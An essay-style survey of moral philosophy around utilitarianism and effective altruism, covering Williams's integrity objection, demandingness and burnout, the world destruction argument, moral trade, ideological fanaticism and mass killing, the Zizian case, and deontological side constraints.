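Bernard Williams thought that utilitarianism damages people's lives even when it asks for no great sacrifice. In 1973 he described George, a chemist whose family is suffering because he has no work. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who will pursue the research more dangerously. In a second case, Jim, a traveller, meets Pedro, an army captain who is about to execute twenty innocent prisoners. Pedro offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots the other one.

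Utilitarians would normally say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought they were probably right about Jim, so he did not mean the cases as simple counterexamples. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams’s Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, interprets the objection as an argument about how utilitarians have to think:

1. People cannot be committed to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
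2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all their projects impartially and as dispensable.
3. So people who accept utilitarianism cannot have commitments.

A commitment, in this sense, is a project that partly defines who someone is. Enjoying a tune is a matter of taste, but a person who studies opera, goes constantly and defends it in arguments may be committed to it. Committed people sometimes give up their projects in an emergency, as Williams thought Jim should, but they don't treat giving them up as an ordinary option. A utilitarian always has to consider abandoning a project, and cannot give it extra weight just because it is their own.

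The objection therefore applies even to someone whose calculations never tell them to give anything up. Railton's Juan loves his wife but would change how he lives if his way of life did more harm than good. Even if he stayed happily married for fifty years, Williams could still say that his marriage depends on a condition that a fully committed husband would not set.

Elizabeth Ashford replied that any plausible moral theory requires people to set their commitments aside in emergencies, and that extreme poverty makes emergencies common. Venkatesh sympathises with this reply, but points out that it addresses only how much utilitarianism demands, while Williams also objected to a state of mind.

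Another reply is that utilitarians should encourage commitments because they make people happier. Even if commitments do make people happier, one person might still do more good without any. Venkatesh borrows a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman in which a child falls through the ice on a pond. If every adult went to help, the ice would break and endanger them all. But if nobody else is going, one adult should. Similarly, a world without commitments could be terrible, even though one more person giving theirs up would improve things.

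Venkatesh accepts that utilitarians cannot have commitments in Williams's sense and argues that we are better off without them. Our projects depend on other people's, so refusing to consider giving up a project for others can damage both the project and our relationships. The first step of the argument is also open to doubt. A campaigner seems fully committed even if she would stop on learning that her campaign was hurting the people it was meant to help. Williams could answer that she would stop for their sake, whereas a utilitarian would also stop to produce a slightly larger benefit for strangers.

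### When nobody can say what is enough

A donor who counts lives saved can see what they have achieved, but someone who hopes to improve the distant future may never find out whether they have achieved anything, so they cannot tell whether they have done their share. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, asks its members to pledge 10 per cent of their income, which gives them a definite stopping point. But the figure is a convention, and the donor with $55,000 who follows it would stop after the first donation even though nothing in the calculation justifies stopping there.

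Maximising the good can demand extreme sacrifice even when the sacrifice is certain and the benefit is not. A 10 per cent chance of saving a life for $5,500 is worth as much in expectation as saving one for $55,000, and in most rows of the table that still leaves the donor very poor. Uncertainty reduces the demand only if the donor also doubts the theory itself, for example by giving some weight to the view that people may keep what they earn.

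If nobody can measure how much good a person does, colleagues may judge them by what they give up. Colleagues can see that someone lives in a bare room and works every weekend, but not whether their research has made a catastrophe less likely. Karnofsky thought showing off self-sacrifice could be positive in moderation, but worried that it might spiral into a problem. This could happen if people compare their sacrifices. Once everyone in a group gives 10 per cent, a member who wants to look especially dedicated has to give 20.

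Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, described a person who abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare, and who cares more about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian than about other people. Such a person could sacrifice a great deal and still choose badly, because a sacrifice can improve his self-image even if it helps no one.

### Evidence on burnout and guilt

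The evidence on how these ideas affect people's mental health is thin. In 2015 Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski published interviews with 22 social justice and human rights activists about burnout. Many described a culture of selflessness that made it hard to look after themselves or admit they were struggling. Gorski and two colleagues later interviewed 17 American animal rights activists who had all experienced burnout. These interviews help explain how burnout happens, but they cannot show how common it is.

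Anne Colby and William Damon had reached a more cheerful conclusion in 1992. They studied 23 Americans chosen for their long-standing moral commitment, and found that most were positive about their lives and did not think of what they did as a sacrifice. But people who had burned out and quit would not have qualified for the study. The samples are biased in opposite directions, so neither represents committed altruists in general.

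Experiments on giving avoid this problem by assigning people at random, but they involve small sums. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people $5 or $20 and told some to spend it on themselves and the rest to spend it on someone else. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening. Aknin and colleagues found a similar effect among 712 students in 2020. Neither experiment can show how people feel after giving away half their income every year.

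Effective altruism has no membership list from which to draw a random sample, and people who left because they were exhausted are unlikely to answer its surveys. In 2023, David Althaus and Ewelina Tur described "impact obsession", the feeling of never doing enough good, but a description does not show how many people have it or whether effective altruism's ideas caused it. Anxious people may be more attracted to demanding ideas. The movement can also relieve guilt. One member has written that they used to feel guilty about most of the world's suffering, and that effective altruism allowed them to concentrate on a few problems where they could help.

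### Rest as a way of getting more done

Most maximisers would tell an exhausted colleague to take a holiday. Someone who works 60 hours a week and burns out after two years works fewer hours in total than someone who works 45 hours a week for three years. Friends and hobbies can help a person keep going, so a maximiser has good reason to make time for them.

This is sound advice for most people, but it justifies rest only to the extent that the rest makes up for lost work. Suppose an evening with a friend takes three hours but lets the fundraiser get the equivalent of two extra hours' work done afterwards. The fundraiser should stay at the office unless the pleasure of the evening is worth more than the lost hour of work. Someone unusually resilient would be entitled to less free time than a colleague who tires easily.

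The reply also fails when time spent on family does not make a person more productive later. A fundraiser with a month to live, who is still well enough to ring donors, cannot use future productivity to justify spending that month with their family. A person who is tired and behind at work because they look after a parent with dementia cannot justify that care by its effect on their work either. Most people would think both were doing something worthwhile, and would not ask how it affected their output.

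A maximiser can count friendship and family as good in themselves. But the family of a child with malaria matters just as much, and the hours someone spends with their own friends and family might instead save that child. Singer accepted that it may usually be best for each of us to look after our own lives first, but he regarded this as a secondary principle and thought the extreme evil of starvation overrides it.

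Wolf argues that the productivity reply also gives the wrong reason for leisure. A saint may discover that a good golf game helps to secure a donation to Oxfam, and may then enjoy playing, but only by happy accident, since the saint could not have taken up golf for its own sake. A friend who learned that the fundraiser visits only to recover for work would similarly complain that the visits are not for the sake of the friendship.

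### Sacrificing other people

In *Governing Least*, the philosopher Dan Moller argues that self-sacrifice is not the hardest part of living as a utilitarian. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, he describes a grandmother who keeps tens of thousands of dollars under her mattress. A relative could give her a fatal push and use the money to save many lives, and nobody would know. In a milder case, a parent who helps a well-paid son with his accounts could secretly give $1,000 of the son's money to charity.

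If saving a life costs $5,500, the $1,000 would cover nearly a fifth of that, and the son would never miss it. If impartiality requires the parent to give away $1,000 of their own, it is hard to see why it would not also require them to take $1,000 of his. Utilitarians have written many books urging people to give more, but very few urging them to take more from their families. Moller does not call this hypocrisy, because hypocrites advocate what they fail to do, and he thinks most people cannot accept such acts even as an ideal.

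A prudent utilitarian would object that thefts and killings seldom go as planned. Moller sets that reply aside because he is addressing people who accept that harming someone for the greater good is at least sometimes right. John Halstead, commenting on the passage, argued that nearly everyone accepts this, since every criminal justice system foreseeably punishes some innocent people and we tolerate it because the system protects the rest of us. Another reader objected that courts do not punish the innocent deliberately, whereas the relative intends to kill the grandmother. Halstead's example shows that few people reject all sacrifice of others, but it does not make pushing the grandmother any easier to accept.

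Singer's 1972 principle does not by itself require people to steal to help others. It requires them to prevent bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and he counted doing something wrong in itself as such a sacrifice. A reader who thinks theft is wrong in itself can therefore follow the principle without robbing anyone. Strict maximisers have no such exemption. Limiting how much people must give up themselves would not create one, because a parent who is allowed to keep their own $1,000 may still have to take their son's.

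## How disagreement about the good produces hostile factions

People who would never lie or steal for the greater good can still work against each other if they are trying to increase different things. Karnofsky gives the example of two groups of longtermists within effective altruism, who want to do as much good as possible and think this depends mainly on the far future. One group, classical utilitarians, counts happiness and suffering equally and thinks that the more people the future contains, the better. The other, supporters of suffering-focused ethics, gives priority to preventing suffering and thinks roughly the opposite.

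He says that in practice the two groups try hard to find common ground. But he can easily imagine a movement so divided that if you learned someone was an effective altruist, they would usually be maximising something you were not, and you would have reason to treat them as an opponent.

### How the weight on suffering reverses the verdict

The two groups can agree on all the facts. Karnofsky's example assumes that most future lives will probably be reasonably good but that some may well be very bad. Suppose that of every 100 future people, 99 have 10 units of happiness each and one has 100 units of suffering. The happiness comes to 990 units and the suffering to 100. Someone who gives suffering w times the weight of happiness will value 100 more people at 990 − 100w.

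| Weight on suffering (w) | Value of 100 more people | Value of 10 billion more people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +890 | +89 billion |
| 5 | +490 | +49 billion |
| 9 | +90 | +9 billion |
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | −110 | −11 billion |
| 20 | −1,010 | −101 billion |

The verdict changes at a weight of 9.9. Two people with weights of 9 and 11 have similar values and would probably agree about most everyday choices, but one would welcome ten billion more people and the other would regret them. If the future could hold a million times as many people, the stakes of their disagreement would be a million times as large, although their values would be no further apart.

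Disagreement about the facts can also put people in opposite camps. A classical utilitarian would oppose a larger population if they expected more than one in 11 future lives to be terrible, while someone with a weight of 11 would support it if they expected fewer than one in 111 to be. Both therefore have a reason to make terrible lives rarer. If the rate fell from one in 100 to one in 200, the value of 100 more people would rise from 890 to 945 at a weight of 1, and from −110 to 445 at a weight of 11.

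### The world destruction argument

Some people give happiness no weight at all. Karl Popper suggested in 1945 that public policy should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in 1958 by imagining a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Doing so would prevent all future human suffering, so a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to do it. Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

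Philosophers have often used this argument to reject negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimise suffering and do nothing else. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians have the same problem. On their theory it would be right to kill everyone if happier beings would take our place. Suppose there are three options:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
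|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

A traditional utilitarian would rank killing and replacing everyone first, leaving everyone alive second, and killing everyone without replacement last. A negative utilitarian would reverse that order.

Traditional utilitarians can answer that their theory favours killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that they would first have to explain how to count possible situations. A critic could instead appeal to how bad the situations are. Negative utilitarianism would make it right to end a near-paradise whose inhabitants all want to go on living, to prevent one mild headache. But traditional utilitarianism would make it right to kill everyone in a paradise with no suffering if their replacements would be slightly happier.

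Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness. We accept killing to prevent suffering in some cases, such as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. But the comparison is weak, because the officer shoots the attacker, whereas someone who destroyed the world would also kill the people they wanted to protect.

He also argues that less would be lost than people suppose, because most creatures on Earth fare badly. He cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They nearly agreed about caged hens, at −8 and −7, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and Shields gave them −8. If specialists differ this much about the same birds, nobody can be confident about the total welfare of all the creatures on the planet.

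Both kinds of utilitarian can reply that destroying the world would almost certainly be a mistake in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals to suffer and nobody left to help them. Even if all sentient life ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Knutsson adds that both camps have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who disagree with them.

Defenders of utilitarianism can also say that a good utilitarian would follow rules that exclude mass killing. Knutsson answers that such rules do not make the killing wrong if it would have the best results, and that a utilitarian who ever calculates consequences will surely do so when the stakes are this high. By utilitarian standards, it might even be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to carry out the killing. One person who misjudged the case could then decide for everyone, as in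 the unilateralist's curse.

Knutsson's argument is effective against traditional utilitarians who dismiss their rivals as dangerous. It doesn't help either theory against someone who thinks a side constraint forbids killing everyone, since that person can reject both. Knutsson is drawn to giving happiness no weight, because he cannot detect that any of his experiences was better than neutral. Other people describe their experiences differently, and he is unsure what more either side can say. If his doubt is justified, the two camps may run out of arguments without either making a logical error.

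### Trading with people who want the opposite

People who cannot persuade each other may still be able to bargain. In the last table, suppose the two camps fight over the future and each has an even chance of getting its first choice. The traditional utilitarian can expect 300 units of net happiness from the fight, less than the 400 from leaving everyone alive. The negative utilitarian can expect 200 units of suffering, more than the 100 from leaving everyone alive. Both should prefer a truce. But if replacing everyone were worth 4,000 units, the traditional utilitarian would expect 2,000 from the fight and have no reason to accept a truce.

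A contributor to the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* thought it would be absurd for utilitarians to insist on taking everything, because the universe has billions of galaxies and they could leave one to existing beings while losing almost nothing. The contributor gave far more weight to the contractarian objection, which appeals to rules that people could agree to live by, than to the utilitarian case for replacement.

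In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) explains how people with opposed values can both gain from an exchange. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that the two donations will cancel out, and that they would both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, which each of them supports. The moral parliament uses the same kind of bargaining to settle one person's moral doubts.

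Suppose each counts a dollar to their own side as 1, a dollar to the other side as −1 and a dollar to Oxfam as 0.3. The results from Rebecca's point of view are:

| | Christopher gives to Oxfam | Christopher gives to gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca gives to Oxfam | 600 | −700 |
| Rebecca gives to gun rights | 1,300 | 0 |

If both keep the deal, Rebecca and Christopher each get 600 instead of zero. The trade can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will value the two opposed donations together at 500, which is still less than 600. Their planned donations don't have to be equal either. If Christopher planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 of it and give the other $9,000 to gun control.

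But Rebecca gains 700 by secretly giving to gun rights, whatever Christopher does, and he has the same incentive to cheat. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism imply that people ought to cheat if nobody can enforce the deal and cheating would not harm their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself is therefore a better trading partner. A movement that loses people's trust by deceiving them also loses the chance to make such deals.

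Donors can show each other their receipts and end the arrangement if one of them cheats. They can also leave a deposit with a third party, which anyone caught cheating would forfeit. If Rebecca had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, her deposit would have to be more than $7,000 to outweigh her gain of 700, which is a lot of money to tie up in order to redirect $1,000.

Receipts cannot show what someone would have done without the deal. If Rebecca was never going to support gun rights and would have given to Oxfam anyway, Christopher has given up his donation to gun control for nothing. On the same figures, he should agree only if he is at least 54 per cent sure that she would otherwise have funded gun rights. A market in such deals could reward people for pretending to have hostile plans.

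This problem is worse for agreements that last for years. *Counterfactual Trust* (Kaufman, 2014) describes a vegetarian who agrees to donate to a charity for poor people if one of its donors gives up meat. The donor might have become vegetarian a year later anyway, and may not know this. Ord therefore expects trades to work best over short periods, and between friends or people whose honesty is well known.

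Ord found few working markets for such trades. Websites in the 2000 and 2004 American elections helped voters in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later ruled that this was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge was meant to match donations to Republicans with donations to Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

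### When a goal seems to justify any cost

Bargaining fails if one side thinks its goal is too important to trade away. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, saw this as the great danger of believing in a final good. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he blamed much of history's political slaughter on the belief that all good things must ultimately fit together in one perfect arrangement. To people who think that arrangement would make humanity happy for ever, no sacrifice seems too great. They conclude that anyone who resists must be ignorant or wicked, and that they are entitled to force them to comply.

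Berlin thought a perfect society was impossible because real goods conflict. For example, complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with equality, and strict justice is incompatible with mercy. Leaders who demand sacrifices to create a perfect society therefore do real harm in pursuit of something they cannot achieve.

Popper was more concerned with what happens when idealists disagree. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, he argued that people can use science to choose the means to an end, but not to decide which ideal society to aim for. Two groups with rival ideals therefore cannot settle their dispute by experiment. If each insists on realising its ideal in full, it has to convert the other or crush it. Popper recommended fighting particular evils such as poverty and disease, since people can agree that these are bad without agreeing on an ideal. Smart's ruler shows that even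 this modest aim becomes extreme when pursued without limit.

A vast future can have the same effect as Berlin's final good, even though a maximiser need not believe in a perfect society and expected value theory counts the costs. On Bostrom's estimate of the future's size, killing a million people would be justified on a simple calculation if it raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 10⁴⁶. Chappell replies that such calculations are nearly always wrong. Berlin would have objected even to a correct one, because he did not think all values could be measured on one scale.

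Believing in many values does not guarantee peace. Two people who value both liberty and equality can fight over which matters more, and governments without any grand ideal have started terrible wars.

### Ideological fanaticism and mass killing

Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, tried to test how much of history's mass killing ideology can explain. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits, which they call the "fanatical triad":

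- **Dogmatic certainty:** complete faith in an authority that cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a leader or a party.
- **Manichean tribalism:** total devotion to one's own group and hatred of an enemy considered evil.
- **Unconstrained violence:** willingness to use any means to win.

The study drew on 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. It focused on intentional killing and excluded accidental famines and pandemics. The ten worst episodes accounted for 68 per cent of the deaths. Althaus and colleagues judged ideological fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The exceptions were the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. They then classified the largest episodes, which killed 253 million people, and attributed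 69 per cent of those deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones.

The count of eight out of ten depends on how one divides up history. Althaus and colleagues split the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting death tolls for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduce the count to seven. The researchers say they are not historians and many of their classifications are uncertain, but they are confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths.

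Their treatment of famine matters more. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they thought Stalin had deliberately made it worse. They excluded famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they judged that nobody had intended those deaths. Including both as non-fanatical lowers the fanatical share from 69 to about 56 per cent. Including both but counting the Great Leap Forward as fanatical makes it 66 per cent.

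The starting date also excludes most of the Atlantic and Islamic slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Adding 30 million deaths for these and including both sets of famines would reduce the share to about 51 per cent, if none of these deaths were counted as fanatical. But an earlier start would also add wars of religion, so it is hard to say whether it would raise or lower the share.

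One reader objected that the Mongols and European colonisers killed on a huge scale because they were much stronger than their victims, and would have done so without any ideology. The reply was that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had given him a right to rule the world. The reader found this weak, since the early Mongol empire tolerated many religions. A commenter defended the study by pointing out that wars between states were relatively rare between 1990 and 2015, when the United States had enormous power. The commenter concluded that the values of the powerful must matter too.

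A more basic problem is that the study selects atrocities and then checks whether fanatics were involved. If eight out of ten atrocities involved fanatical movements, but so did eight out of ten comparable conflicts without an atrocity, fanaticism would not have made atrocities any more likely. Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and one billion people alive today could count as ideological fanatics, and most of them will never kill anyone. The definition of fanaticism also makes the result easier to reach, because one of its three traits is a willingness to use extreme violence, which anyone who organises a mass killing has already shown. Only the other two traits can help to explain why they did it.

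Other researchers agree that ideology matters but differ about how. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, found that all three were associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, religion more strongly than ethnicity. In his model, the basic motive is the desire for territory, which group identity strengthens. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, connects such killings to radicalised ideas about security, so the people responsible may believe they are protecting their country from a threat. *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants* traces extreme behaviour more to personality and life experience than to doctrine.

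### Vague targets and false certainty

Karnofsky worried that effective altruists are pursuing something nobody can define. The people in the Althaus study had the opposite problem, because they were sure they knew what the good was.

Doubt about what is good should make people less willing to fight over it. Someone evenly split between giving suffering a weight of 1 and a weight of 20 would value 100 more people at 0.5 × 890 − 0.5 × 1,010 = −60, so they would have little reason to join either camp. Someone certain of the lower weight would see a gain of 890, and someone certain of the higher weight would see a loss of 1,010. Doubt offers less protection if one theory's stakes are so large that they determine the result.

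Certainty alone does not make someone dangerous. Althaus and colleagues contrast fanatics with Martin Luther King, who had strong moral convictions but listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence. They also imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who would revise his Nazi beliefs in response to evidence. They consider him less dangerous than a fanatic for that reason, though he might do terrible harm before changing his mind.

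A vague target makes false certainty harder to correct. An engineer who is wrong about a bridge may see it collapse, but nobody can check a leader's claim to be improving the next million years. Vagueness also leaves more room for disagreement, as Popper feared, but false certainty looks like the greater danger. People who are sure they have the right target may see no point in talking to their opponents, whereas admitting they could be wrong would give them a reason to continue.

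### Cooperation and splits among effective altruists

Nobody has counted how often disputes about values in altruistic communities end in cooperation and how often they end in a split. Koehler agreed with Karnofsky that effective altruism could easily have become bitterly divided and had not. In at least one documented attempt at a truce, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a suffering-focused group, worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy in 2019 on guidelines for how each camp should write about the far future. Critics complained that the guidelines discouraged people from expressing pessimistic views. Because the agreement was between a small group and a major funder, it may reflect unequal power as much as mutual respect.

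A community can look peaceful because dissenters leave quietly. Suppose 60 members hold the majority view and 40 hold another, and each year 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second leave. After ten years, about 36 of the first group and eight of the second will remain, so the minority will have shrunk from 40 per cent of the community to 18 per cent.

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) argued that something like this was happening. Harri Besceli had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's programmes, and thought the movement had become more ideological and less interested in the truth. Besceli wrote that people who shared its principles but doubted its usual conclusions felt they did not belong and drifted away. Besceli had once managed grants to local groups and judged the groups mainly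 by how many members moved into jobs that seemed important, but later considered this a mistake because it gave organisers a reason to push people towards approved careers.

Many readers disagreed. Tristan Katz argued that effective altruism had always aimed to answer the question of how to do the most good and then act on the answer. A science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and still encourage pupils to question things. Another reader doubted that the movement's conclusions were anywhere near as secure as established science. The head of CEA's growth team replied that a question helps no one unless somebody acts on it, and asked for evidence that growth was harming the community.

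The evidence on either side is thin. Besceli cited a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 per cent of respondents called effective altruism an ideology, but people who answer such polls are not a random sample. A reader pointed to the movement's 2024 survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable, though longer-standing members were less satisfied than newer ones. But a satisfied community can still be dogmatic, and another reader noted that CEA had adopted its growth strategy too recently for the survey to show the strategy's effects.

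Besceli was describing conformity, which is very different from ideological fanaticism. Members can steer newcomers towards particular jobs without hating anyone or approving of violence.

### The Zizians

The most extreme case connected with these circles is a small group called the Zizians, named after Ziz, the pseudonym of the blogger Jack LaSota. According to 2025 reports by the Associated Press and Wired, LaSota had spent time among the Bay Area rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism and is interested in clear thinking and the risks of artificial intelligence. LaSota and a few followers combined strict veganism with unusual theories about the mind, and came to regard leading rationalist organisations as corrupt. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others during a protest at a rationalist event in California.

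In January 2025 David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, died in a shootout in Vermont. Federal prosecutors charged a person linked to the group with his murder, and the defendant pleaded not guilty. Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, was killed the same month. He had been expected to testify against former tenants accused of attacking him in 2022. Prosecutors there charged another person linked to the group in the killing. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025, but none of the charges LaSota faced that year were for a killing. All of these charges are accusations.

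Even if prosecutors proved every charge, that would not show that the defendants acted because of their beliefs about the good. Lind had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and the shootout in Vermont began with a traffic stop. People who join a small, isolated group may also have been troubled before they adopted its ideas.

Reporters have connected six deaths to the group, including those of two members. At the average American homicide rate of about six per 100,000 people a year, a population of 10,000 would have about six killings in a decade. Rationalists and effective altruists are mostly well educated and probably less violent than average, so their ideas could still be to blame. But a handful of deaths cannot establish that the ideas make people violent without evidence of how many people hold them and how those people would otherwise have behaved.

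## How common-sense moral limits are used as a test

Most people who hear an argument for cheating donors or killing a patient reject it before finding a faulty step. They are using common-sense limits to test the argument. A clash with these limits can mean that the moral theory behind the argument is false, that the theory is sound but somebody has miscalculated, or that common sense is prejudiced. In the 1780s most people in England thought that sex between men was a serious crime, and they would have used the same test to dismiss Bentham, who argued that it harmed nobody.

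It can be reasonable to reject an argument's conclusion before finding the mistake in the argument. Suppose an argument for the misleading leaflet has five independent steps, and the fundraiser is 90 per cent confident in each. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the five steps guarantee the conclusion, the fundraiser cannot consistently hold these levels of confidence and also be 95 per cent sure that the leaflet would be wrong. At least one of these figures has to change, but the arithmetic doesn't show which.

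### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Moral philosophers usually handle such conflicts with a method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with some general principles and some judgements about particular cases. Where these conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together.

Suppose the fundraiser begins with the principle that people should always save as many lives as possible, but also judges that doctors must not kill patients for their organs and that nobody has to help strangers abroad. The principle conflicts with both judgements. After reading Singer on the drowning child, the fundraiser might drop the judgement about strangers, because they can't explain why distance should matter. They might keep the judgement about doctors and instead revise the principle, so that people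 should save as many lives as possible without killing anyone. But many people think a bystander may steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which the revised principle would forbid.

The result of testing principles against moral convictions depends on which convictions a person starts with. A slaveholder convinced that some people are natural slaves could have adjusted his principles to match. Defenders of the method answer that he should also have considered everything else he had reason to believe, including the fact that he profited from his conviction. This would expose some prejudices, but two careful people could still reach different conclusions. Singer has long argued that many moral intuitions are products of evolution and culture, and that a theory does not have to fit them. Chappell (2026), in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, raises the related worry that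 someone could find a pattern that matches everything they call "wrong" and then realise that they have no reason to care about that pattern.

### Why the limits might bind in their own right

Nozick bases his defence of side constraints on the fact that people live separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the person who suffers also benefits. Utilitarians weigh gains and losses across a whole society in the same way. But if a surgeon kills one patient to save five, one person loses everything for the benefit of others, and there is no larger being who both bears the loss and receives the benefit. Nozick concluded that nobody may use a person like this without their consent.

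Nozick distinguished a constraint from a goal. Someone whose goal is to minimise violations of rights, whoever commits them, should punish an innocent man if that would stop a mob from killing several people. Someone who treats the man's rights as a side constraint must refuse, even though the mob will then commit more violations. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe.

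The transplant case is the best-known evidence for constraints. Utilitarians usually reply that a real surgeon could never be confident of a good result. But most people's objection to killing the healthy patient (called Chuck in *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell 2023) does not seem to depend on what happens afterwards. They still think the killing is wrong if we stipulate that nobody will ever find out, and they would be alarmed by a doctor who spared Chuck only because a scandal might keep other patients away.

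Utilitarians can try to explain this reaction away. A strict rule against murder is right in nearly every real case, so people who have absorbed the rule will recoil even from an imaginary exception. *The Rights Objection* also suggests that we neglect the other five patients because we treat the existing distribution of healthy organs as if it had moral authority. These explanations weaken the evidence for constraints but don't refute it, because evolution and upbringing also helped produce the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians still hold.

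Karnofsky said something similar about honesty, which he thinks is useful but "also just good". He could mean that honesty is one more good to promote, in which case a person should tell one lie whenever it would prevent two equally bad ones, or that it is a constraint, which would rule out the lie even then. He did not say which he meant, and his case for moderation does not require him to choose. But the difference matters to the fundraiser, because a large enough gain could outweigh honesty if it is only one good among many.

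### Why not break a rule once to prevent more breaches?

Nozick himself asked whether it is irrational to accept a constraint against doing something instead of trying to minimise how often it is done. If killing is so terrible that nobody may do it, it seems odd to forbid the one killing that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. A person who refuses to kill can seem to care more about their own innocence than about the victims.

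One reply is that people can respect something without trying to produce as much of it as possible. As T. M. Scanlon pointed out, someone who betrayed a friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much they valued friendship. Frances Kamm also replies that constraints give people a status. If it is wrong to kill one person even to prevent five killings, then everyone has a kind of inviolability, including the five who die, whereas nobody would have it if the killing were permissible. Critics answer that people could instead have the status of someone whom others must save, which isn't obviously worth less.

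*The Rights Objection* asks what the six people in the transplant case would want if none of them knew who had the healthy organs. Each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the doctor killed the healthy person, and a one in six chance otherwise, so all six would favour the killing. But Chuck, the healthy person, knows who he is and has not agreed to this. If all six had agreed in advance, many defenders of constraints could accept the killing, because people can waive their rights. The argument shows that such an agreement would be prudent, but not that a doctor may treat Chuck as though he had made one.

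Moderate deontologists also have to say how many lives must be at stake before killing one person is permissible. Suppose scientists could kill Chuck and use his body to grow a million organs, saving a million people. A moderate might allow this but not allow killing him to save five. *The Rights Objection* argues that any threshold between five and a million would be arbitrary. An absolutist doesn't need a threshold, but seems to have to forbid a procedure that would certainly save millions and have only a tiny chance of killing Chuck.

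Constraints on harm also depend on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes Maria, who will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. In one case she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die without her help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital only by driving over him. Most people think she may leave him in the first case but may not kill him in the second. Wilfred might ask why he should care about the difference, since he dies either way. Maria could answer that in the first case he needs something from her, while in the second his absence would benefit her only because he is in her way.

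### Whether a strict limit would forbid almost everything

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) sets out in full the argument that the usual constraints on doing harm lead to paralysis. In one example, you are offered $1 to shake a sealed box of enchanted dice. If the dice come up below their average, you save a life. Otherwise you kill someone. People who believe in constraints would presumably refuse, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone.

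Driving to the supermarket is similar. The trip slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. There is a significant risk that a single trip will do this. If it does, the new person will drive, have accidents and perhaps have children, none of which would have happened if you had stayed at home. Over the centuries, your trip could cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

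A consequentialist can let these unforeseeable effects cancel out, but someone who gives extra weight to the harm they do cannot. Such a person might count a death they cause twice as much as a death they allow, while counting a saved life the same whether they save it themselves or allow it to be saved.

| Choice | Extra deaths | Lives saved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the supermarket | You cause 1,000 | You save 1,000 | 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 |
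| Stay at home | You allow 1,000 | You allow 1,000 to be saved | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Work to improve the distant future | You cause 1,000 | You save 3,000 | 3,000 − 2,000 = +1,000 |

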